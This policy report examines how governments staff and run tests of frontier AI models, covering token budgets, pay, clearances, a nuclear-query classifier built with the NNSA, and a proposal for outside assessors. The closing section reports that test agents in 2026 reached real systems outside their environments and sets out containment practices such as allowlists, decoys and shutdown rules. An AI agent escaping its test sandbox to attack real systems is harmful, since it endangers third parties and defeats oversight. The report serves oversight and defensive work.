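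Even the quickest of these routes would use up much of a 30-day window if the government started it when the model arrived. If a contract is already in force, that delay falls before the window, but the government has to sign the contract in time and correctly predict what expertise testing the next models will require. Britain's nuclear regulator took about 18 months to set up a framework for hiring specialists, in a field where needs are much easier to predict.

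### What a cheap test misses

One way to finish on time is to run shorter tests. Testers normally limit how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) a model may use on a task. If the model reaches the limit, they record a failure, even if it was close to succeeding.

AISI's July 2026 briefing *More compute, more capability* shows how much the token budget matters in cyber security tests. It uses the 80 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes four times out of five. The leading models had a horizon of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was also about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget, so a body that tested only at the smaller one would underestimate both what models can do and how fast they are improving. No model finished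 the 32-step attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI used the 2.5 million limit in its own comparison of open and closed models, so the comparison gives little indication of how far open models lag when an attacker can exceed that limit.

Extra computing raises scores much more on some tests than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised token limits well above the usual ones on seven benchmarks. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on difficult mathematics and on an exam of expert-level questions, but by only about 0.3 points on medical conversations and on one of two software benchmarks. In the short cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached 50 million tokens, so the 14-hour horizon is probably too low as well. AISI is trying to define the smallest budget that gives an informative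 result, and to predict the results of large runs from small ones.

The short tasks are affordable. With 71 tasks and five attempts at each, the cheap version uses at most 0.9 billion tokens per model and the thorough one at most 17.8 billion. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, the cheap version costs less than $2,000 and the thorough one at most about $36,000. Longer tasks cost more. AISI finds that the tokens a model needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a person would take, so an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long one takes billions. At the same price, five attempts at each of 20 week-long tasks would cost at least $200,000, which is half the maximum the US centre could have spent on an average evaluation.

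Governments can pay for more tokens more easily than they can get more testing time. Testers can run many attempts side by side, but they can't split a single long attempt, because each step depends on the last. Epoch lets models work on MirrorCode for weeks at a time. In a 30-day window, a three-week run would leave nine days to study what the model did, and too little time to repeat the run if the software failed. Only earlier access or a longer window would solve this, whether governments employ the testers or contract them.

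### Five developers, twenty models

The average number of models in testing at once is the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each one takes. If five developers each release four models a year and give the government access to each for 30 days, the longest period in the US order on cyber testing, the 20 models add up to 600 days of access a year. Dividing by 365 gives an average of about 1.6 models in testing at once.

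Suppose also that each model occupies ten testers for the whole window, perhaps two each for cyber security, biology, chemistry, safeguards and behaviour. The average workload is then 16 people, but the workload on a given day could be far from that. If release dates were random, no window would be open on 19 percent of days, and three or more would be open on 23 percent. The last column of the table gives the number of testers, in teams of ten, that would be enough to cover every open window on at least nine days in ten.

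| Models a year | Days of testing per model | Average windows open | Average testers needed | Testers needed to cover nine days in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 0.8 | 8 | 20 |
| 20 | 30 | 1.6 | 16 | 30 |
| 40 | 30 | 3.3 | 33 | 60 |
| 40 | 60 | 6.6 | 66 | 100 |

Doubling the length of the tests has the same effect as doubling the number of releases. Forty models a year would mean eight from each developer, not far above OpenAI's recent rate of about seven. The table understates real peaks, because rivals often release models within days of each other.

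AISI has more than 100 technical staff and could handle most of these cases if they did little else, but many of them do research. The US centre would struggle with the second row. Its $10 million a year comes to about $330,000 for each of 30 testers, which must cover computing, contracts and management as well as pay.

At Britain's nuclear regulator, a specialist contractor costs about twice as much per day as an employee, so contracting is cheaper only for work that fills less than half the year. With 20 models a year and 30-day testing windows, one team of ten would be busy on 81 percent of days, a second on 49 percent and a third on 23 percent. On cost alone, the government should employ the first team and use contractors when it needs a third, while the second would cost about the same either way. This assumes that contractors are available at a few days' notice and charge only for the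 days they work. Firms will want to be paid for keeping people on standby, and employees can improve the tools between models, so both considerations favour employing the second team too.

### The case for contractors

Supporters of contracting can reply that the payroll argument compares a new contract with an existing team. A government without a team would have to recruit one under civil service pay limits, while a specialist firm already has people and software. AISI itself used an outside fund in 2024 to increase its number of tests quickly. In an earlier study of token budgets, the security firm Irregular ran experiments alongside AISI's, and AISI reported that both sets showed large gains from bigger budgets. Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors combine occasional thorough reviews with automated monitoring and extra checks after major changes, partly because they doubt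 that governments alone would be agile enough.

Experience in nuclear regulation supports part of this reply. The French regulator accepted a revised inspection plan the month after it announced the deep crack at Penly 1. Its own staff and the separate expert institute were already working on French reactors, so neither had to wait for a contract.

A standing contract can provide the same readiness if the supplier reserves people for it. Otherwise they may be busy testing another model or working for another client. If the EU AI Office and the US centre both asked SecureBio to assess the same new release, its biologists would have two urgent jobs in the same month.

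### Dividing the work

Employees are best suited to maintaining the testing tools, because the work is continuous and every later test depends on it. When AISI's researchers wanted to see how larger token budgets affected results, they could run five benchmarks in their own software, Inspect, with the same instructions and token limit for every model on a given benchmark. A body that rented its software would have had to ask the supplier first.

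One-off expert studies suit contractors, universities and national laboratories. According to Stotles' *AISI ChemBio*, AISI wanted suppliers for its chemistry and biology tests to write questions and marking schemes, grade answers and measure how well human experts do, with detailed guidance from its own staff. The products of these studies, such as a record of how well chemists answer a set of questions, are still useful when the next model comes out, so a few months' delay in buying them does little harm.

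Delay matters more for experiments that measure how much a particular model helps people. When bids closed for AISI's cyber experiments in August 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led Epoch's index. By October 2025, when the contract was due to end, GPT-5 had taken the lead and another model had since overtaken it. The results could still show whether a model's help matters and for whom, but AISI would need quicker tests to judge the latest model.

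Urgent retests, such as checking whether a developer's fix works, should go to whoever already has the software, access to the model and permission to see the results. An in-house team will usually be the quickest. A contractor on retainer could be nearly as quick if the developer has already agreed to let it use the model. Without that agreement, the contractor has to wait for the developer, even if its government contract is in force.

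## Pay and the competition for specialists

A government that wants a team ready to test the next AI model has to recruit largely from the industry it is testing, because it cannot transfer a private developer's engineers as it could transfer its own nuclear specialists. In the 1950s most people who understood reactors worked for governments or their laboratories, so politicians could later staff a safety body by moving them. Congress had the Atomic Energy Commission's research managers moved to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the French parliament took safety specialists out of France's atomic energy commission.

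Governments already employ some of the people they need, including specialists in breaking into networks and in how weapons work. The New York Times reports that AISI draws its staff from intelligence agencies, universities and tech companies, and AISI's interim director was a senior AI official at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The hardest people to find are engineers who can get the best performance out of a frontier model, because most of the places to learn that skill are the developers themselves.

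By the 2000s nuclear regulators were also competing with companies for staff, so their recent record is more useful here than their early history.

### What governments and companies pay

The AI Security Institute's 2026 *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*, an open invitation to security experts and software engineers, lists five pay levels.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
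|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £40,850 | £24,150–£34,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £48,540 | £36,460–£46,460 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £63,165 | £41,835–£51,835 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £76,475 | £48,525–£58,525 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £76,475 | £68,525 | £145,000 |

The allowance makes up between 37 and 49 percent of total pay. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so their pay differs only in the allowance. These jobs are outside the government's standard pay framework for digital and data staff, so the ministry can pay an engineer nearly twice the base salary without raising everyone else's. The drawback is that a colleague with the same base salary and no allowance earns about half as much.

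The American figures below are annual limits or offers set by the federal government.

| Pay authority | Highest salary | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, technical staff | £145,000 (about $195,000) | 2026 |
| US General Schedule, the main federal pay scale | $197,200 | 2026 |
| US critical pay, for posts that need exceptional expertise | $253,100 | 2026 |
| US Tech Force, two-year posts for technologists | About $200,000 | December 2025 |

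AISI's top salary, which took a special allowance, is about the same as the ordinary ceiling on US federal pay. But that ceiling applies to the most senior staff in expensive cities, and a younger engineer on the General Schedule may earn far less. Agencies can pay special rates in occupations where they can't recruit, but only up to the same ceiling. The standards institute that houses the US centre has its own pay bands, which give managers more freedom over starting salaries and raises but also have a ceiling. Critical pay goes higher, but the law allows only 800 such posts across the government.

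The June 2026 White House order directed the federal personnel office to expand the Tech Force's recruitment of cyber security specialists within 60 days. That could help the security agencies, which run the order's classified tests, but the order has no specific provision for recruiting the biologists and chemists that the US centre needs. The centre's $10 million budget limits its hiring more than the pay scale does. If a senior tester costs $250,000 a year including benefits, 40 of them would use the whole budget.

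The European Commission hires many of the AI Office's technology specialists as contract staff. Graduate-level contract staff start on a basic salary of around €4,000 a month. Some also get allowances, and they pay a low EU tax instead of national income tax. Their contracts are normally limited to six years in total, so the office has to replace even those who want to stay.

None of these employers can match pay at the leading AI firms. The New York Times reports that many of AISI's staff turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed his account.

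Much of the difference comes from shares, which a government can't offer. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, by the newspaper's account in May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, shares worth $50,000 in early 2023 would be worth about $11 million, before dilution from later share issues. A government can't close that gap with a better pay scale, so it can only try to pay enough that people who want the job can afford to take it.

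### Britain's missing inspectors

In the late 2000s Britain's nuclear regulator, then the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate within the Health and Safety Executive, was short of inspectors just as the government wanted new reactors. Tim Stone, an adviser to ministers, reviewed it in 2008 and found it had 169 trained inspectors and needed 228, according to *25% pay increase needed to meet nuclear safety watchdog recruitment target* (Baker, 2009).

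The shortage was not new. Prospect, the inspectors' union, put it at 35 people in *Pay crisis threatens nuclear fallout* and said that a review completed in October 2006 had found a pay gap of 10 to 12 percent. The union had an interest in higher pay, but Stone's estimate of the shortage was larger than the union's. In *Nuclear inspectors welcome call for pay boost*, Prospect said that the inspectorate needed 20 more people for its existing work and 30 for new reactors, and that 50 of its 170 inspectors were due to retire within five years.

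The Independent's *Recruitment crisis leads to nuclear safety fears* reported that a Health and Safety Executive spokesman admitted the shortage was delaying approvals of new designs and changes to existing plants. It was also delaying the safety reviews that reactors must pass before their operating lives can be extended. He insisted that the day-to-day running of the reactors was not affected. The inspectorate was doing its most urgent work first, so the shortage mainly slowed work that could wait, but an AI testing body has less work of that kind.

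Stone recommended raising starting pay by a quarter and giving existing staff a rise. The inspectorate meanwhile hired temporary staff, relied on French and American regulators for some work, and offered recruits up to £15,000 to relocate. The Treasury agreed to "significant" interim pay rises until the government could take the inspectors out of civil service pay arrangements, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *The United Kingdom's Fifth National Report on Compliance with the Convention* (2010). Because many people with nuclear experience lived near Cheltenham, the inspectorate also opened an office there in 2009, about 250 kilometres from its headquarters near Liverpool.

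By 1 May 2010 the inspectorate had 204 inspectors, 35 more than in Stone's review. That was still 24 below his target, although the Health and Safety Executive considered it enough for current duties. The rise came within about 18 months, so better pay probably helped. But the inspectorate had also opened the new office, run an intensive recruitment campaign and abolished its upper age limit (27 of the 204 were over the former retirement age of 60), so it is impossible to tell from the numbers how much of the improvement was due to pay.

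New inspectors also needed help from experienced ones, because few knew anything about regulation, although all had worked in a relevant industry for several years. With more than 30 arriving each year, the inspectorate had to replace informal help from colleagues with a planned training programme. It also looked for disciplines in which it had only one expert. It spent £9 million on technical support in 2009–10, two and a half times what its successor, ONR, spent in 2025–26, even before allowing for inflation. Some of that money went on assessing new reactor designs, but the total suggests that a regulator short of staff can come to rely on contractors.

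Britain had tried higher pay before. In July 1987 a minister told Parliament that two substantial increases in inspectors' salaries should bring in the recruits the inspectorate needed (Hansard, 1987). In November 1988 it had 127.5 inspectors and planned to have 140 by April 1989 (Hansard, 1988). Twenty years later it was short of inspectors again. A single pay rise loses its effect if salaries in industry keep growing, which is why Stone also wanted a regulator that could adjust its own pay.

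That took more than five years. The government drafted an order to create the new body but did not put it to Parliament before the 2010 election, and the next government paused the plan. ONR became a public corporation in April 2014. Shortly before that, its deputy chief executive said that despite "massive" recruitment it was "running just to stand still". Leftly's *The reactors are coming but the nuclear inspectors are going*, which quotes him, also reports that the share of technical staff over 57 had fallen from 60 to 40 percent in three years. The Health and Safety Executive's figure for inspectors in 2010 was only 30 percent, so the two sources probably cover different groups, but by either measure much of the workforce was close to retirement.

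ONR's staff costs then rose from £43 million in 2016–17 to £60.9 million in 2020–21, according to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2022). Part of the increase paid for new duties after Britain left the European nuclear treaty, Euratom. ONR could pass most of the increase on to the companies it regulates, but AISI can't charge developers, so a similar increase there would come out of the ministry's budget.

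### Why good technical staff leave the NRC

The NRC uses a pay scale much like the General Schedule. An employee who stays in the same grade takes 18 years to climb its ten steps, with longer waits between the later steps. Lutz and Cole report that technical experts who reach the top two grades can seldom rise further unless they become managers. Former NRC officials at their workshop also said that strong candidates were turning down jobs because industry offered higher starting salaries and better raises.

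Hiring was slow as well. In 2023 the NRC took an average of 148 days to hire someone, compared with a government target of 80, and ranked 23rd out of 24 agencies of similar size. It was trying to hire 400 people that year. The NRC's inspector general blamed a cumbersome process, and also turnover and too few staff in the personnel office.

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 lets the NRC hire people for certain posts without the usual competition and pay bonuses for exceptional performance. These powers could speed up recruitment and reward a few outstanding people. They are less helpful to an experienced engineer who has reached the top of her grade and expects only cost-of-living raises. Lutz and Cole recommend special pay rates for engineers like her, but under the federal pay ceiling these would help younger staff more. Their other proposal, adding senior technical posts that don't involve management,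 would help her more.

One workshop participant called the "exodus of quality talent" frightening, and Lutz and Cole write that many senior leaders have recently left. Nearly a third of the staff could already retire. The workshop is better evidence of why people leave than of how many do, and its participants had all left, some after reaching the top. Job insecurity is another reason to leave, and a bonus is unlikely to reassure people who think their shrinking agency may cut their jobs.

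### Ways around the pay scale, and their cost

The US government's oldest way around its own pay scale is to have contractors run its laboratories. The contractor sets a scientist's salary within a budget that the Energy Department oversees. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission pays for her time, it also pays a share of the laboratory's overheads, and the expertise she gains stays at the laboratory. Hiring private contractors also avoids the pay scale, but at a higher daily rate.

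A public corporation can pay its own staff more and keep their knowledge, but setting one up requires a law. It also needs a reliable income to fund the higher salaries.

IRSN hired its experts on private-law contracts, which don't follow the civil service pay scales. The merger then left one authority with two sets of employment terms. A ministry that hires testers on special contracts could face the same problem if it later turns them into a permanent regulator.

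Governments can also borrow people through secondments, in which an employee works elsewhere for a time and then returns to her employer. AISI takes some staff this way. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, many non-profits and federally funded research centers for up to two years, extendable by two more. The secondee can keep her normal salary, and the two organizations agree on how to share the cost. The US centre could therefore borrow a weapons scientist on her laboratory salary without creating a post for her.

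Secondments have other drawbacks. Someone who comes for a year and needs three months to learn the testing software does nine months of useful work, then takes her experience back to her employer. The Act doesn't cover ordinary companies, and a secondee from a developer would bring a conflict of interest.

AISI's technical allowance is quick to introduce and needs no new organization. But the ministry must keep approving it, and a tester who moves to another government job may lose half her pay. That makes it harder for testers to spread their knowledge through the rest of the civil service.

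### What attracts people other than money

AISI is the best evidence that a government can recruit frontier AI specialists without matching their market pay. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads its red team, studied at Harvard and then chose AISI over a tech job in San Francisco. Ian Hogarth, its co-founder and chair, sold his Anthropic shares after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. He called the decision "expensive" but right.

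AISI attracts staff partly by advertising early access to models from several developers, plenty of computing power, influence on government policy, and the freedom to publish and pursue research ideas without pressure to make a product. A researcher at one company would normally see only that company's unreleased models. If developers stopped sharing their models, AISI would lose some of these benefits and could lose staff as a result. A body with legal powers to demand models would be less exposed to this risk.

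We can't tell from the people who accepted these jobs how many others refused because of the pay. AISI's examples are also likely to be unusual. A founder who has already made money, or a recent graduate without a family, can more easily accept below-market pay for a few years than a mid-career engineer with a mortgage can. Hogarth also had a mortgage, but he was a tech investor. The New York Times still lists recruitment among AISI's challenges.

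Former NRC officials also said that a sense of purpose had drawn them to the agency and that its mission was one of its best recruitment tools. But they described good candidates choosing industry because of quite small differences in raises. So a mission seems to attract applicants, while pay seems to have more influence on whether they accept and how long they stay. If so, the main test for AISI is how many of its best people are still there in five years.

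Some of its staff call their work a government "tour of duty", which implies that they expect to leave. To keep 100 testers, a body needs 50 recruits a year if people stay for an average of two years, but only five if they stay for 20, as many nuclear inspectors have. When stays are short, slow hiring leaves more posts empty. If a body hires 50 people a year and starts looking only when someone leaves, it has about 20 empty posts at any time at the NRC's 148 days per recruit, and about 11 at the 80-day target.

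High turnover has some advantages in a field that changes this fast. Staff who arrive from developers bring recent knowledge that long-serving civil servants would lack, and those who leave may take good testing habits back to industry. Turnover is less useful among weapons specialists and the people who maintain the testing software, whose work depends on knowing the institute's own tools and past results.

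### How many testers a large country might need

Stein and colleagues estimated that a jurisdiction as large as the United States would need hundreds of public auditors. They calculated this separately from data on other industries and from experts' estimates for each type of test.

One estimate of audit staffing for advanced AI divides the number of audit staff at US regulators of other risky industries by each industry's revenue. It then multiplies the result by $25 billion, its figure for American revenue from advanced AI.

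| Field | Audit staff | Revenue | Staff per $1 billion | Scaled to a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security of nuclear plants | 36 | $0.36 billion | 67 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Civil aviation | 1,822 | $63 billion | 29 | 600–900 |
| Cyber security of power grids | 11 | $0.81 billion | 14 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | $185 billion | 6.5 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings of securities | 30 | $161 billion | 0.2 | Under 30 |

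The highest estimate is the weakest because its revenue figure is spending on cyber security for nuclear plants, which the researchers derived by dividing a worldwide market figure into assumed shares. The figure is so small that a slight error in it changes the result a great deal. The numbers in the nuclear row are also inconsistent, since 36 staff and $0.36 billion give 100 staff per billion. Aviation and medical devices are better comparisons because they use the revenue of the regulated industry, and they give a range of 100 to 900.

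The researchers acknowledge a deeper problem with the method, which is that an industry's size may be a poor guide to how many audits it needs. If AI revenue doubled while developers released the same number of models, the estimate would double without good reason. The counts also leave out the people who design audits, and for several regulators the researchers assumed staff divided their time equally among their listed tasks.

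The second estimate comes from specialists who were asked how many people each kind of audit would take for a single model. Eleven replied, of whom three worked for AI developers, three for regulators, three for non-profits and two for universities. They thought that within one to three years, if the risks turned out to be high, four kinds of test would each need between 10 and 100 people for a month: expert red-teaming, tests of what a model tends to do, studies of how people use it, and studies of its wider effects.

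Together the four add up to between 40 and 400 people for a month per model, or between 67 and 667 people working full time for 20 models a year. The estimates from the two methods therefore overlap, but this is weak confirmation because there were so few replies and the ranges are so wide. Even the low estimate of 40 people per model is four times the ten testers assumed earlier in estimating how many models a team could handle. Stein and colleagues expect private auditors to take on some of the work if the number of audits grows, so not all of these people would have to be public employees.

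At $250,000 each, 300 auditors would cost $75 million a year. That is seven and a half times the US centre's budget and three-quarters of the $100 million a year that the Great American AI Act would authorize. The $100 million would also have to cover computing. If auditors stayed for two years on average, the centre would have to hire 150 a year to maintain a staff of 300, competing with developers and every other government building a similar team. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping some spare capacity and a pool of accredited outside experts for busy periods, with framework agreements to bring them in quickly. They would fund the public body with a mix of public money and industry fees.

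## Classified information and secure test facilities

Some specialists a government hires can't do their most sensitive work until a security agency has vetted them. They also need rooms and computers approved for classified information, which few organizations have. For tests that depend on classified knowledge, a government's preferred staffing model matters less than who already has the clearances and approved facilities.

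### Why a tester may need secrets

To judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester may need classified information. She has to know whether the model's answers are correct, and whether they address problems that hold weapons programmes back, because a correct answer about an easy step adds little danger. Either kind of knowledge may be classified. Her questions may be too, since a good list shows which steps matter, and so may the marked answers, since they confirm which of the model's guesses were correct.

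The difficulty varies by field. Scale AI was able to have outside experts choose the questions for its chemistry test, and university biologists can write many of the questions about biology. Nuclear weapons are at the other extreme because American law has a special category for them, called Restricted Data. According to the federal regulations on eCFR, it covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on using that material to produce energy. Declassified information is exempt, which is why power companies can discuss reactors openly.

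The definition of Restricted Data depends on the subject of the information, regardless of who wrote it. eCFR's *How is information initially determined to be RD?* explains that new information must fall within this definition before officials can classify it as Restricted Data. A model that pieced together a weapon detail from public documents might therefore produce something that officials would classify, and a tester without clearance would be unable to recognize it.

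Private companies can apply to the Energy Department for a permit to see some Restricted Data. But these permits exclude Top Secret information and anything about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, according to eCFR's *Categories of available information*. A developer or private test company therefore can't use a permit to get the answers it would need to grade a test of an AI model's nuclear weapons knowledge.

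### Eight months for a clearance

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment website for people with security clearances, reports that defence contractors' staff wait an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance. Officials take 20 days to open the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. Over those 243 days, about five models would take the lead on Epoch's index if the recent pace continued. Someone who stayed in the job for two years would wait for a third of that time, though she could do unclassified work meanwhile.

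| Process | Days | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| First Top Secret clearance, contractors' staff, 2026 | 243 | Average of all cases |
| First Secret clearance, contractors' staff, 2026 | 197 | Average of all cases |
| First Top Secret clearance, Energy Department, early 2023 | 109 | The department's own figures |
| Top Secret investigation only, 2026 | 60 | Fastest 90 percent of cases |
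| Moving a cleared person within the Defense Department, 2026 | About 2 | Accepting the earlier vetting |

The Energy Department's figure also comes from ClearanceJobs, and the last two rows come from the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)* (2026). The council, which oversees vetting across the US government, reports that Top Secret investigations used to take 157 days. Its 60-day figure leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, which makes a big difference. If that figure and the contractors' 97-day average described the same cases, the slowest tenth would average about 430 days. This is only a rough estimate because the populations differ, but specialists who have lived and worked in several countries could easily end up in the slowest tenth. GAO has also found errors and gaps in the government's clearance statistics, including unmeasured time at the start of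 the process.

The council estimates that about 80 percent of workers can start their jobs before the final decision, although only about half of agencies supplied data. But workers who start early may not be allowed to read weapons secrets.

The quickest solution is to use people who already have clearances. The Energy Department's weapons laboratories, the NSA and several federally funded research and development centers have such staff. The US centre can borrow them through its taskforce, and its agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). AISI's recruits from the British intelligence agencies have also been vetted before.

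### Testing Claude for nuclear knowledge

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has helped Anthropic use classified knowledge without disclosing it to the company. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear Safeguards for AI*, the agency's staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment before they and the company began work on a nuclear classifier.

They then wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. The company turned the list into the classifier, which labels conversations as they happen.

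Testing the classifier raised a second secrecy problem, because Anthropic didn't want to show the government its users' conversations. It generated artificial ones from example prompts that the NNSA supplied, more than 300 in all, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, the agency checked the labels, and the company adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

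The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. The 3.8 percent it got wrong were therefore all missed weapons queries. Since it missed 5.2 percent of the weapons queries, they must have made up about 73 percent of the test (3.8 divided by 5.2), which leaves only about 80 harmless prompts out of 300. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 percent of harmless conversations would still have about a one in eleven chance of flagging none of those 80.

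Real users ask about weapons far less often. If 100 in a million nuclear conversations were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others, it would catch about 95 dangerous conversations and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Anthropic found false alarms once it began running the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, including some set off by conversations about events in the Middle East. A second program that summarizes several flagged conversations together recognized these as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

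This account comes from Anthropic, though the NNSA checked the labels. It reports the classifier's accuracy but not what the agency learned about Claude's knowledge of weapons, so outsiders can't judge how serious the original danger was. Any warning sign too secret for the shared list is presumably also missing from the classifier.

The agency may have had another interest in the work. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the partnership as a search for safe ways to use Claude in top secret environments. An agency can reasonably want to know both whether a model is dangerous and whether its own staff can use it, but the answers may affect each other.

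Anthropic planned to share its method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The method suits a danger that specialists can describe in a list. It would be harder to use in cyber security, where an attacker and a defender may ask a model for the same thing.

### A proposal for outside assessors

The NSA helps develop the classified cyber benchmark under the June 2026 order, and its director decides which models meet the threshold. Mingyan (Iris) Liu criticized this combination in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026). She argued that, with nobody outside to catch errors, the NSA might delay a model that isn't dangerous or miss one that is. Developers also have less reason to join a voluntary scheme if they can't see the test or check that the agency applies it consistently to their rivals.

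Liu wants the Defense Department to hire federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as assessors. She names four: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have cleared staff and secure facilities, and because their agreements restrict outside work, they don't depend on money from the developers.

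Under the proposal, the agencies would still write the benchmark. When a developer volunteered a model, the department would issue a task order and the developer would give the research center access. The center would test the model in an isolated environment, keep complete logs, and send the department a classified report on whether the model exceeded each threshold, fell short of it, or gave inconclusive results. The NSA's director would then decide. Liu takes the idea from FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services, in which independent assessors examine a service and government officials decide whether to accept the risk.

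She concedes that the arrangement would cost money and time. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), which reproduces the memo, includes these estimates:

| Item | Liu's estimate |
|---|---|
| First year: facilities, hiring, computing | $30–75 million |
| Each later year | $20–50 million |
| Evaluations a year at first | 15–30 |
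| Staff-years for running evaluations | 20–30 |
| Staff-years for building secure infrastructure | 12–18 |
| Staff-years for writing reports | 6–10 |

Liu calls the staffing figures very general and hypothetical, and says the department and the centers would have to produce a formal estimate. The total of 38 to 58 staff-years is less than 1 percent of the 6,053 that Congress allows the department to use at such centers each year. The running costs are between about $700,000 and $3.3 million per evaluation, while the US center has been able to spend at most $400,000. Liu also admits that the research centers are "not perfectly insulated" from the government.

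The lack of insulation may matter more than she allows. By her own account, the sponsors of all four centers are agencies that the order put in charge of the scheme. The NSA sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so under this proposal the "independent" check on the NSA could come from a body whose future depends on the NSA. The department could avoid this by giving the work to one of the other three centers, though the NSA is part of the Defense Department too.

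A bigger gap is that the assessors would only check models against the benchmark. If the agencies had left out an important kind of attack or set the threshold wrongly, even a perfectly run assessment would repeat their mistake. The FedRAMP comparison is weak here because cloud companies can read and dispute the standards they have to meet. Liu could answer much of this objection by also asking the assessors to report on the benchmark.

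The 30-day window is also a problem for Liu's plan, because the department would need a standing order and reserved staff before a developer came forward.

Liu rejects the US centre as the assessor partly because its budget is too small for this many evaluations. But she estimates that her alternative would need at least three times that budget in its first year, so Congress could remove the obstacle by giving the centre the same money. Her other reason is harder to answer. She thinks security agencies are unlikely to pass classified work to a body that publishes its findings.

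### What secrecy costs

Scientists usually find mistakes in a test by trying it themselves, but only people with security clearance can try a classified benchmark. An academic without clearance who suspected that the questions were too easy, or that the token limit was too low, could not confirm it or publish a correction. Such mistakes could have a large effect, since AISI's figures for the length of cyber task that models can handle changed sevenfold with a bigger token budget.

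Secrecy also limits who can do the testing. Normally only US citizens can hold an American security clearance, and many of the field's best researchers are citizens of other countries. An American leads AISI's red team, so Britain at least has gained from recruiting across borders. Universities may be unwilling to let staff spend years on work they can't publish.

Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* raises the question of who can see the evaluation results. In June 2026, officials told the US centre to stop publishing, and analysts cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* doubted that the government would keep sharing findings if security agencies had more control.

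There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because publishing a cyber test would let developers train on the questions and might show foreign spies which weaknesses the NSA knows about. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing the threshold for review, much as export controls use public measures such as processor speed. A capability is harder to state in one number, because the result depends on how much computing the testers allow, but the government could publish that allowance too. Developers would then know in advance whether to expect a review, and outside researchers could debate whether the threshold was right.

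The NSA also uses the models it judges, which gives it a conflict of interest. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the review covers systems that could both strengthen cyber defences and make attacks easier. An agency that works on both defence and attack is well placed to recognize a dangerous hacking tool. But DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, reported three weeks after the order that some of the agency's staff had lost access to an Anthropic model. The agency could therefore have to judge a company's next model during a dispute over access to the current one.

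In August, the NSA's deputy director asked for access to all models and linked the talks about testing to the agency's wish to acquire new AI faster, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). The White House had told developers that the scheme would exclude models whose weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) anyone can download. Outside researchers can test those models freely, but they can't compare their results with the classified benchmark.

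These objections are weaker for nuclear tests than for cyber tests. Much of what a tester needs to know about weapons design is already secret, and few people outside government could check her work even if she published it. Private companies and universities have many capable cyber security testers, so a fully classified process for cyber tests excludes far more outside criticism.

### Keeping the model inside the test

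If the model runs on the developer's servers, every question testers ask leaves the secure room, so a classified test usually needs a copy of the model on approved government computers. The government then has to protect that copy, which may have its safeguards off. The June order makes access subject to conditions on cyber security, insider risk and intellectual property. Approved computers may also be scarcer than commercial ones, which could force testers back to the small token budgets at which tests understate what a model can do.

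Containment is as important for unclassified tests as for classified ones. In 2026, tests run by AI developers, by a contractor and by AISI each reached real systems outside the test. To test hacking ability, testers give a model tools and encourage it to break into systems, so a mistake in the network settings can lead it to attack real ones.

On 16 October the US centre, the NSA and the homeland security department's cyber agency published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. The Vanguard USA reports that they cover organizations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. Under the practices, testers should block all network connections except those on a short approved list, send the approved traffic through a monitored gateway, and rebuild the test environment for each use where possible. They should attack their own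 controls before relying on them, and plant decoys that reveal when an agent goes where it shouldn't. Organizations should have a rule for shutting agents down if monitoring fails, and senior managers should approve any restart.

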